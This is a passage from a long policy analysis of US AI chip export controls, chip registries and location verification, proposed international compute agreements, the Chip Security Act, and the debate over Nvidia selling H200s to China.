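If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, a 90-day wait uses up 90 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 15 days of the lead. A six-month lead would then last for about twelve generations, even with China's pace unchanged. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the wait uses up 45 days and the lead lasts for four generations. If it multiplies the speed by ten, the wait uses up 81 days, close to the table's assumption. The rule therefore uses up little of the lead while AI adds little to AI research, but much more as self-improvement accelerates, which is when Amodei most wants the rule.

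If a company sold its new model to the public during the wait, Chinese developers could learn from it, and perhaps use it in their own research, before its maker was allowed to. Delaying release for the same period would prevent this, and ChinaTalk notes that governments can combine release delays with limits on development. The wait would also have to bind every leading American company. When Anthropic alone delays a model by six weeks, it mostly loses ground to Google and OpenAI, and the American lead over China hardly changes.

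### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

Export controls widen the lead without obliging anyone to slow down. American developers have strong reasons not to, because their closest competitors are other American developers. A company three months ahead of Google and nine months ahead of DeepSeek feels pressure mainly from Google, and would still feel it if Chinese AI development stopped completely. Amodei said at Davos in January that fear of China was the main thing preventing a slowdown. If so, a longer lead should help a great deal. But his September call for a binding law implies that commercial rivalry matters as much, in which case a longer lead would mostly let American companies keep racing each other with less to fear from China.

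The current administration has shown little interest in using the US lead to slow down. KPBS reports that President Trump dismissed calls for his government to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead. NDTV observes that he and Amodei nevertheless agree that the US must stay ahead of China. The programme's restrictions on China therefore have support in Washington that its restrictions on American companies lack, and Congress could well pass only the former. People who supported the programme mainly because they fear losing control of AI would then have helped build a lead for people who intend to use it to race.

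The belief behind the controls can make this worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says many American policymakers and think tanks treat the contest as zero-sum, because they expect whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to gain a decisive advantage. For an official who believes that, the sensible course is to finish first, so they have no reason to stop at a lead of 12 months or use any of it to slow down.

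Supporters of pacing can reply that a lead is necessary for a slowdown even if it does not guarantee one. This is a fair point against opponents of all controls, since it would be much harder to win support for restraint if the United States were level with China. But it means that Amodei's case for export controls depends on the prospects for domestic law. A legislator who accepts his reasoning could insist on passing the export controls and the domestic law together. Mowshowitz supports the three bills, but doubts that the requirements for risk reports, testing and audits would be strong enough to stop a company determined to get round them.

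### Whether denial makes China race harder

Critics also argue that tight controls cause the race they are meant to make safer. In The New Indian Express, Sinha applies a two-player race model from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. Depending on these values, both players pause or both race. In between, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will take advantage, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

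Sinha thinks Amodei has this last situation in mind. He reports that in the model it ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply is reduced. By his count, the September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. He adds that Trump makes the prize look bigger by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", which shrinks the range in which any agreement makes sense.

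The model addresses whether the laggard wants to sprint, whereas Amodei's proposal addresses whether it can catch up. A China with a sixteenth of America's computing power may badly want to sprint and still not catch up within a 90-day wait. That is enough for a short slowdown but not for one lasting many years, because China can use the time to build its own supply. It is already trying to do so. According to NDTV, Xi Jinping is putting money into self-sufficiency at every stage of AI production, and Beijing has avoided buying the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell.

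Bauschard worries about a Chinese response more dangerous than a sprint, and cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that Chinese leaders might act before an American advantage became permanent. If they believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American AI effort. The lead that Amodei sees as breathing room would look to them like a reason to act soon.

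There is no good evidence yet on how likely this is, but the risk depends on what Chinese leaders think the United States will do with its lead. They have most to fear from the policy of Dodge and Hochberg, who want to deny China as much as possible, go as fast as possible and refuse all agreements. Amodei's version should alarm them less if they believe the American slowdown is real, but so far they have little reason to. China's foreign ministry answered the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". A binding American speed limit, with evaluators whose findings China could see, would be better evidence of restraint than an essay. Washington could adopt one without relaxing any export controls.

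## The case for building supply-chain control into an international agreement

Dodge and Hochberg want export controls instead of a treaty, and Amodei wants to keep them in place while the US negotiates. Some researchers would go further and write control over chips into the agreement itself. Under this approach, usually called conditional access, only countries that accepted limits on AI, and inspectors to check them, could buy advanced chips.

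Access to chips would then reward governments for joining, and records of chip sales would help show whether they comply. A government that wants to keep buying chips has a reason to admit inspectors, who can compare the number of chips they find with the number it bought. The United States would lose some of the head start that export controls protect, because a rival that complies gets the chips too.

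### Chips in exchange for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes two institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would write safety standards and audit countries against them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

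The agreement could start with few members, because the key supply-chain companies are in the United States and a handful of its partners. Other countries would join so that they could buy chips. Members would track their chips, have regulators assess large training runs in advance, and forbid any that were too risky. Ordinary electronics would be exempt. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

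Belfield expects the agency to begin among American allies, without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fear of espionage. But he argues that the agreement would treat China better than the export controls of 2024 did. Those controls cut China off from advanced chips whatever it did, whereas the agreement would let it buy them once inspectors could verify its assurances.

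A country that broke the rules would lose its right to import chips until it complied again. Belfield thinks this would hurt because stockpiled chips become uncompetitive within a few years, sometimes within months, as new generations arrive. But the punishment would be slow, since a country that cheated the day after a large delivery could go on training with those chips until they were obsolete. The threat should therefore work better against a government that lets its standards slip than against one that has decided to build advanced AI as fast as it can.

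### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give China a central role and set much stricter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. They want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

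They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore form an executive council, recruit nearly every other state, and keep chips and chipmaking inputs from those that stayed out.

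The draft agreement would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using DeepSeek's R1 model, but nobody could lawfully train another like it from scratch, because training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let developers do more with the same number of operations.

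Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By comparison, the American remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to 758 or more H100s.

A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China could each verify compliance independently rather than rely on a common inspectorate. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. A country that broke the agreement would face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt the country's project if necessary.

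Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. Belfield's plan needs less political will, because allies could start it without China and companies could keep training frontier models under supervision. But it would leave China's development unchecked until China chose to join.

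### From sales records to inspections

Under either plan, inspectors would have to count the chips, confirm where they are, find out what they are computing and visit the sites.

The count starts with a registry. Each chip would get a unique identity at the factory, and sellers would log every transfer until the chip was destroyed. Belfield thinks a basic version, which needs no new technology, could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A later stage would add a chain of custody, making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip.

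Inspectors would not have to see every chip. Suppose they pick n serial numbers at random from a large data centre's register and ask to see those chips. If a share p of the chips has gone missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Random checks are therefore good at catching large diversions, which a frontier training run would require.

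Smugglers can evade the chain of custody. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips. The last recorded holder may no longer exist by the time an auditor arrives.

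A location check could reveal the move much sooner. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key, so that another machine cannot answer for it. The server measures the time t between challenge and reply. Since the signal makes the journey twice, a chip whose signals travel at speed v can be no farther away than

d = v × t ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore challenges a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and gets its reply in 6 milliseconds. The chip is then within 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 km. Even if a smuggler had a link that ran at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be 900 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds, or 26 over fibre. (Belfield writes that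 a chip diverted from Europe to China would reply a few microseconds late. The delay would really be tens of milliseconds, which makes the check easier than he suggests.)

Someone hiding a chip's location can delay its reply to a server but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, provided nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply may only mean a busy network or an indirect cable. The method also works less well near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip is not in China only if the reply arrived in under a millisecond, which leaves little time for the equipment to process the signal.

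Location checks are close to ready. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, and some Nvidia customers now use a related system. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines data from the server with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. On 30 November 2026 the company told "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) that they must install the software if they are outside the United States. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties for customers who do not comply.

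Learning what a chip is computing is much harder. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor sees nothing of the computation itself, which protects the owner's secrets. However, a chip serving a chatbot's customers is also busy, so the test can confirm that a chip is free but not what a busy one is doing.

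Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training new models from running existing ones (inference). They want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chip to do this, but expect that reliable checks will need inspectors with physical access until the coalition develops those mechanisms.

Belfield mentions the cruder option of limiting how fast exported chips can exchange data, so that a buyer cannot join them into a large training cluster. The limit would have to be severe, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s despite their slower links.

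Inspectors can visit data centres and factories without waiting for better chips. The difficulty is political, because companies fear that inspections would expose their trade secrets. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for the same reason. He would limit visits to the largest clusters and have inspectors open randomly chosen racks only to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors stay with the chips. A halt probably requires this, since a developer could start a prohibited run the day after a visit.

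### How many hidden chips would break a limit

The lower the limit on training, the fewer chips a cheat has to hide. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 1.23 × 10²² operations in 180 days. Dividing a training limit by that number gives the number of H100s a secret cluster would need to reach the limit in six months.

| Limit on one training run (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 180 days |
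|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 80 |
| 10²⁵ | about 800 |
| 10²⁶ | about 8,100 |
| 10²⁷ | about 81,000 |

If a registry covered a million H100s, inspectors enforcing a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could lose track of several thousand chips and still be fairly confident that no one had broken it. Under the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose, losing track of even 100 would be too many. Their 16-chip rule helps, because 16 H100s in one room would need about two and a half years to reach that limit, but five such rooms working together would need only about six months. Training over ordinary long-distance connections is currently slow and awkward, and Belfield says progress in it would weaken the case for his own plan.

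Verification gets harder as algorithms improve. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, so an agreement that limits capability has to keep lowering its cap on operations, and violations of a lower cap are easier to hide. An agreement that began with a generous cap might be easy to verify at first but very hard ten years later.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to putting some of these checks into law. In May 2025, Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every exported AI chip. The bill would also have ordered a study of "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip computes, and of ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips.

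The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a longer version to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the department a year instead of 180 days and lets exporters meet the requirement through location checks of the kind described above, on-site audits, or regular statements from a trusted operator that it still has all its chips. The text does not mention workload verification or direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware for tracking.

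Two of its provisions would be useful for arms control. The department may keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user, which is in effect a registry. It must also advise Congress on whether countries could have easier access to chips that carry security mechanisms. This would be a limited form of conditional access, because a country would get better terms for accepting checks on its hardware without promising anything about how it develops AI.

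Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the final defence package. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last necessary approval the day before. The leaders had not yet released the final text, though people familiar with it described the changes as minimal. Congress, which has passed a defence package every year for half a century, still had to vote. In November the Trump administration had still not endorsed the measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

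If the final law resembles the June text, strong hardware checks might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to assess better mechanisms and up to two more to require them. The checks would then apply to chips at the time of export, not to those already abroad.

Meanwhile the supply chain may become less concentrated. Belfield thought in 2024 that the concentration was unlikely to change for the foreseeable future. Scher and colleagues are less confident and warn that bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, which, taken literally, would leave the US with between 57 and 76 per cent of its control after four years. This is a reason to start with a registry and human inspectors rather than wait for better hardware that would make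 their work less intrusive.

### Matching the limit to the means of checking it

Chip control is most useful when a violation requires many advanced chips in one place. The table lists what inspectors would need for different kinds of limits.

| Limit | Main evidence | How much chip control helps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips a country holds | Sales records, factory output, random counts | A great deal, if every maker reports |
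| Very large training runs | Chips at each site, workload checks, power use | A great deal |
| Small training runs | Workload checks, informants | Little, since a small cluster is enough |
| Speed of AI research done by AI | Division of computing power between research and customers, staff interviews | Some, but only with access inside the company |
| Research into better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers | Very little |
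| Human control of military decisions | Command procedures, exercises, software | Almost none |

Scher and colleagues accept that chip controls cannot enforce every restriction. They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their restrictions on research, because a researcher may need little hardware to develop a new idea. Monitoring chips would only partly help enforce Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement. Inspectors might notice if a company reserved most of its chips for internal research, but they would need to see its records to know whether people or AI agents were directing the work.

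Inspectors cannot verify a promise about military decisions by counting chips. Suppose a country agrees that an officer must approve every strike an AI system recommends. Inspectors could count every chip in its defence ministry and still not know whether that officer exists, reads the recommendations or has time to reject them. A software update could also remove the approval step overnight without any change to the chips. Such promises may still be valuable, but governments would have to judge compliance from other evidence, such as military exercises, doctrine and intelligence.

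### Chips outside the registry

An American registry would include chips from Nvidia and TSMC but not those that Chinese companies design and make in China. Belfield's plan does not cover these chips while China is outside the agreement, and the threat of losing imports weakens as China's own chips improve. His case depends heavily on his 2024 judgment that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away".

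The halt that Scher and colleagues want would need reliable figures on the output of Chinese chip factories. China might refuse to provide them even if it wanted an agreement, since it is building those factories to escape foreign control and providing the figures would show its rivals how well it was doing. If it refused, American intelligence would have to estimate production from the equipment and materials the factories buy and the power they use. An estimate wrong by a few per cent could still support a generous cap on chips, but it would be useless for finding an 80-chip cluster.

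Competition from Chinese chips could also weaken the American registry. The June text of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if security mechanisms unduly burden American companies and enough foreign chips without such mechanisms are on the market. If Chinese manufacturers began to export in volume, Nvidia could argue that tracking was driving customers away, and the department might waive the requirements just as the world's chips became harder to count.

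### Whether buyers would trust the checks

A government that installs foreign chips in its data centres may fear that a tracking feature has other functions. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying in August 2025 that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, because hackers could use it too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to location checks on similar grounds. Chinese officials have also warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star.

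The objection is strongest against remote enforcement, which Belfield includes among his options. A small processor on the chip would periodically need a new cryptographically signed certificate, and without one the chip would slow down or stop. This would solve the problem of a country cheating after a large delivery. It would also let whoever issues the certificates shut down another country's data centres, and few governments would accept that from a rival.

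A location check needs no such power, since the chip only has to sign a reply. *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software runs on the customer's own servers, with no GPS receiver in the chip and no remote off switch. That should reassure buyers, but inspectors have less reason to trust software on a machine that the customer controls. A treaty would need a check that both sides could examine, with published code and servers that neither side ran alone. Physical inspection avoids some of this difficulty, which is another reason to expect an early agreement to depend more on human inspectors than on hardware.

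Even a technically sound check may look biased if one country writes the rules. Under the bill's June text, the Commerce Department would keep the records and could add countries to the list of forbidden destinations. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. Committee chairman Brian Mast presented the bill as a way of "winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Buyers also know that Washington restricted chip-design software in May 2025 and relented weeks later in a trade truce, so a country that obeyed every AI rule could still fear losing its chips in a tariff dispute.

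Belfield anticipates a milder version of this complaint. He expects critics to call the agreement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and thinks large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent its conditions. An independent agency with published criteria would help, because the seller would no longer decide whether the buyer meets them. This would probably not satisfy China unless the same inspectors could enter data centres in Virginia and Texas. Scher and colleagues accept reciprocal inspections, but Congress has shown no sign of accepting them.

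Washington may also have little to offer China in return for inspections. Eastland reports that the same defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and that Nvidia has stopped selling China even the older H200. American negotiators could not promise China the best chips while the ban lasted. But the ban might end well before the stronger security mechanisms become compulsory, and human inspectors would then need to watch any chips that Washington agreed to sell.

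## The case for looser controls: dependence through trade, or agreement first

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants to sell more chips to China so that Chinese companies keep relying on American technology. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, wants Washington to narrow its export controls, partly because he thinks Beijing would then be more willing to discuss AI governance. Triolo studies Chinese technology policy at the Asia Society, an American institute, and is a partner in a consultancy. Both men would let Nvidia sell an older chip to Alibaba, but Huang's argument doesn't depend on an agreement with China, whereas Triolo hopes freer trade will make agreements easier.

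### Huang's case for selling to China

Huang accepts that some chips should be off limits for national security reasons. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he told lawmakers on 1 December that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry and give Huawei an opening. He had made much the same argument on a 2025 earnings call, complaining that China's AI market, which he valued at $50 billion, was "effectively closed to U.S. industry".

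Much of the dependence he has in mind comes from software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia owns. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its programs for Huawei's, so Huawei sells fewer chips, has less money to improve them and attracts fewer programmers. If Nvidia can't sell to China, Huawei gains sales, money and programmers, and may eventually win customers outside China too. Huang also stresses that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China, so their choice of tools affects everyone else's.

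David Sacks made a similar case inside the Trump administration, according to Triolo. Sacks questioned a policy that Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had set out in 2022. Until then the United States had tried to keep China a certain distance behind, which Triolo calls a sliding scale, but Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead. Sacks thought this gave Chinese companies an enormous incentive to replace American hardware and software, and then to compete with American products abroad. He and Huang preferred to sell China less advanced chips and keep its developers "addicted", an approach that Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared to a drug dealer's.

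Huang's Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), also fits a sliding scale. Huang argues that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that the United States should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. He does not say how large the American advantage should be, or what Washington could make China do once China depended on American technology.

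Nvidia would profit from chip sales to China whether or not they made China dependent, so its lobbying is poor evidence that the sales would create dependence. At the same hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang presents Nvidia's interests and the country's as the same. In April he said that conceding the Chinese market would be a "disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

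### The decision to license the H200

The Trump administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a weakened chip designed for China under the 2023 limits, now needed a licence that BIS would presumably refuse. In July it allowed sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. According to *Trump Says the US Will ‘Referee’ Nvidia’s Chip Talks with China* (Alleyne, 2025), Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing its own security concerns.

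In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips* quotes him as saying that the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, since the government would take 25 per cent. He said conditions on the sales would protect national security and the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were not part of the deal. He did not mention keeping China dependent. But Triolo credits Huang and Sacks with persuading him by arguing that the H200 was already more than 18 months behind the best American chips.

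The government collects its share through a 25 per cent import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips enter the United States, where importers pay the tariff, before they go on to China. The government may have chosen this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS put the decision into its rules in January 2026 by moving to case-by-case review. Nvidia had to show, among other things, that American buyers had enough chips. Triolo also mentions a requirement to disclose customers. He thought Beijing was unlikely to let Chinese companies meet it. 24 Chasa's *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа за китайски компании* reports that when critics attacked the approvals in November, the Commerce Department answered that applicants had to meet substantial extra security requirements before they could get case-by-case review. The approved buyers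 included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Triolo regards them as private firms that would use the chips overwhelmingly for civilian purposes.

Nvidia itself stopped shipping licensed H200s to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November 2026 without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

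Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier, after news reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating allegations that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this and says its business is lawful. Some American officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, but MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that officials disagreed about the evidence. Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia reinstated in late November, told the Senate that he had not believed she was a spy. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), nobody knows whether she influenced his lobbying. BIS issued its remote-access rule four days after he resigned. The scandal made chip sales politically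 harder to defend, but the Commerce Department kept and defended its H200 policy.

### When dependence becomes leverage

A seller gains power over a buyer only if it can credibly threaten to stop selling and the buyer can't quickly find a substitute. Stopping chip sales is a weaker threat than stopping gas sales, because a country can keep using the chips it has already bought for years, while gas has to be replaced as it is burned.

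Suppose a country has one million chips, imports 400,000 a year and makes 100,000 a year itself. If its supplier cuts it off, it keeps the chips it already has, and after a year it has 1.1 million instead of 1.5 million, a shortfall of 27 per cent. That would hurt a developer trying to keep up with American rivals. But if the country had stored a year's imports in advance, it would have no shortfall in the first year. If it used that year to raise its own output to 500,000 a year, it could replace the imports, and a cutoff would no longer be a threat.

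China may already have such a reserve. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington has already allowed their export, and a ban on new sales would not remove them.

Stockpiled software stays useful for less time, because programmers who rely on CUDA need Nvidia's updates and new chips. This is probably the best reason to expect some dependence. But a buyer that fears a cut-off can start moving its programs to other chips while its Nvidia chips still work.

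Washington also backed down within months from its recent threats over the H20 and chip-design software. Beijing has learned that the United States will cut off supply but may not hold out for long. More trade would make holding out even harder because the seller would become dependent too. A company earning tens of billions of dollars in China would have a strong reason to lobby against a ban.

Amodei thinks the strategy is based on a misjudgment of Beijing. In a January essay quoted by The Korea Times, he wrote that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", because they will develop their own industry whatever Washington does. That will take many years, and selling chips gives China a large boost in the meantime. If he is right about Beijing's intentions, American leverage will shrink every year, but China will keep the computing power it gained through trade.

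Renting chips to Chinese companies would give Washington more leverage than selling them, because the companies cannot stockpile computing time and would have none once they lost access. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian hub, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). When BIS restricted such rentals in November, Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

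The dependence argument therefore supports a policy that Huang does not emphasise, in which the US refuses to sell China the chips but licenses their rental and keeps the power to end it. The drawback is that a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips and take the finished model home. Ending the rental would stop the company from training more models on those chips, but it could keep using the ones it had already trained.

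### What Beijing's refusal implies

The dependence argument also holds only if the buyer is willing to become dependent. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales that Washington had licensed. CNA cites a July report in The Information, a technology publication, that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. In the following months, several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each.

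Chinese companies wanted more H200s than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered millions of units of a weaker Nvidia product that needs no special permission. Beijing is therefore raising its own companies' costs to avoid dependence on US chips.

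Beijing can shield Huawei from competition even without the American bans that Huang says protect it, and has done so while American sales were legal. It reserves inference for Chinese processors, which guarantees Huawei and others a large market in which to improve, and admits some of Nvidia's H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. The United States then strengthens Chinese AI by selling chips, but gets little of the main benefit Huang promised, which was to hold back Chinese chipmakers.

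A defender of sales could reply that American policy made Beijing suspicious. Triolo reports that Beijing reacted badly to American talk of "addiction" and probably told companies not to buy the H20. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China might buy freely from a supplier that promised never to cut it off, but keeping that promise would mean giving up the supplier's leverage.

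Beijing's caution also weakens one argument against sales. If China admits only a limited number of chips, an American licence for many more will do less damage than the licensed number suggests. But American negotiators are also unlikely to gain much by offering H200s. They would probably have to offer newer chips or chipmaking equipment, and it is harder to persuade Congress to accept those sales.

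### Whether sales to China pay for American research

Supporters of sales also argue that Chinese customers fund the research that keeps American companies ahead. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Four such quarters would bring in $9.6 billion, about a fifth of the market Huang described.

This argument is currently weak for Nvidia, because it has more orders than chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. But The Vanguard USA reports that Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting. While that lasts, Nvidia can sell most of the chips it can't sell to China to other customers, and its research budget stays about the same. The argument would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

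Triolo's case for looser controls is stronger for companies that sell chipmaking equipment. He cites an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls imposed significant costs on the American firms whose technology they were supposed to protect. Chinese factories that cannot buy American machines also give Chinese toolmakers a place to test and improve their own. American toolmakers may therefore lose these customers permanently, whereas Nvidia is losing sales only for now.

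### Chatham House on the limits of hardware controls

Huang and Amodei disagree about selling chips, but both assume that chips largely decide who leads in AI. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published by the London think tank Chatham House in April 2026, rejects that assumption. It argues that restricting semiconductors made sense during the Cold War, when computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, but that AI now improves in other ways as well.

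Its first objection is that demand for AI chips is so strong that smugglers and resellers find ways round the rules. Malaysia and Singapore have allegedly served as grey markets. Chatham House compares this with spyware, where brokers have reportedly helped the trade grow despite regional export controls. But a control that misses some chips still blocks the rest, and the same applies to the leaks that Dodge and Hochberg cite.

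A more fundamental argument for looser controls is that developers can get more from the same chips by improving a model's design, its use of memory or the way it produces answers. Chatham House points to DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals, although the controls had limited the company's computing power.

Whether such gains defeat the controls depends on who else gets them. Let C be a developer's computing power and A the efficiency of its algorithms. Its effective computing power is then

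E = A × C

If American developers have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers and both use the same algorithms, the American advantage in E is 16. A Chinese discovery that quadruples efficiency cuts the advantage to four. Once American developers adopt the discovery too, the advantage returns to 16. That may not take long, because DeepSeek publishes its models and many of its methods.

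Shared efficiency gains still matter for safety, because a dangerous capability remains dangerous even when a rival has a better one. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. A model that needs 16 units of computing power today would need one unit in four years. A country with a sixteenth of America's chips could then build today's most dangerous American model without importing any chips. Chatham House's argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on export controls to prevent a danger than to using them to preserve a lead.

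Its third objection is that the economic gains from AI depend on how quickly companies and public services adopt it, and many uses don't need the largest model. Triolo adds that China's plans put adoption first, with a target of bringing AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. But serving millions of users takes many chips even if each model is small, so hardware still limits adoption.

Chatham House concludes that the United States and its partners should "govern through layers" by setting computing thresholds for training powerful models, restricting what users can ask of a finished model and at what scale, and checking who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It expects rivals to find three layers much harder to evade than one. If each layer independently stopped 70 per cent of attempts, only 2.7 per cent (0.3³) would get through all three.

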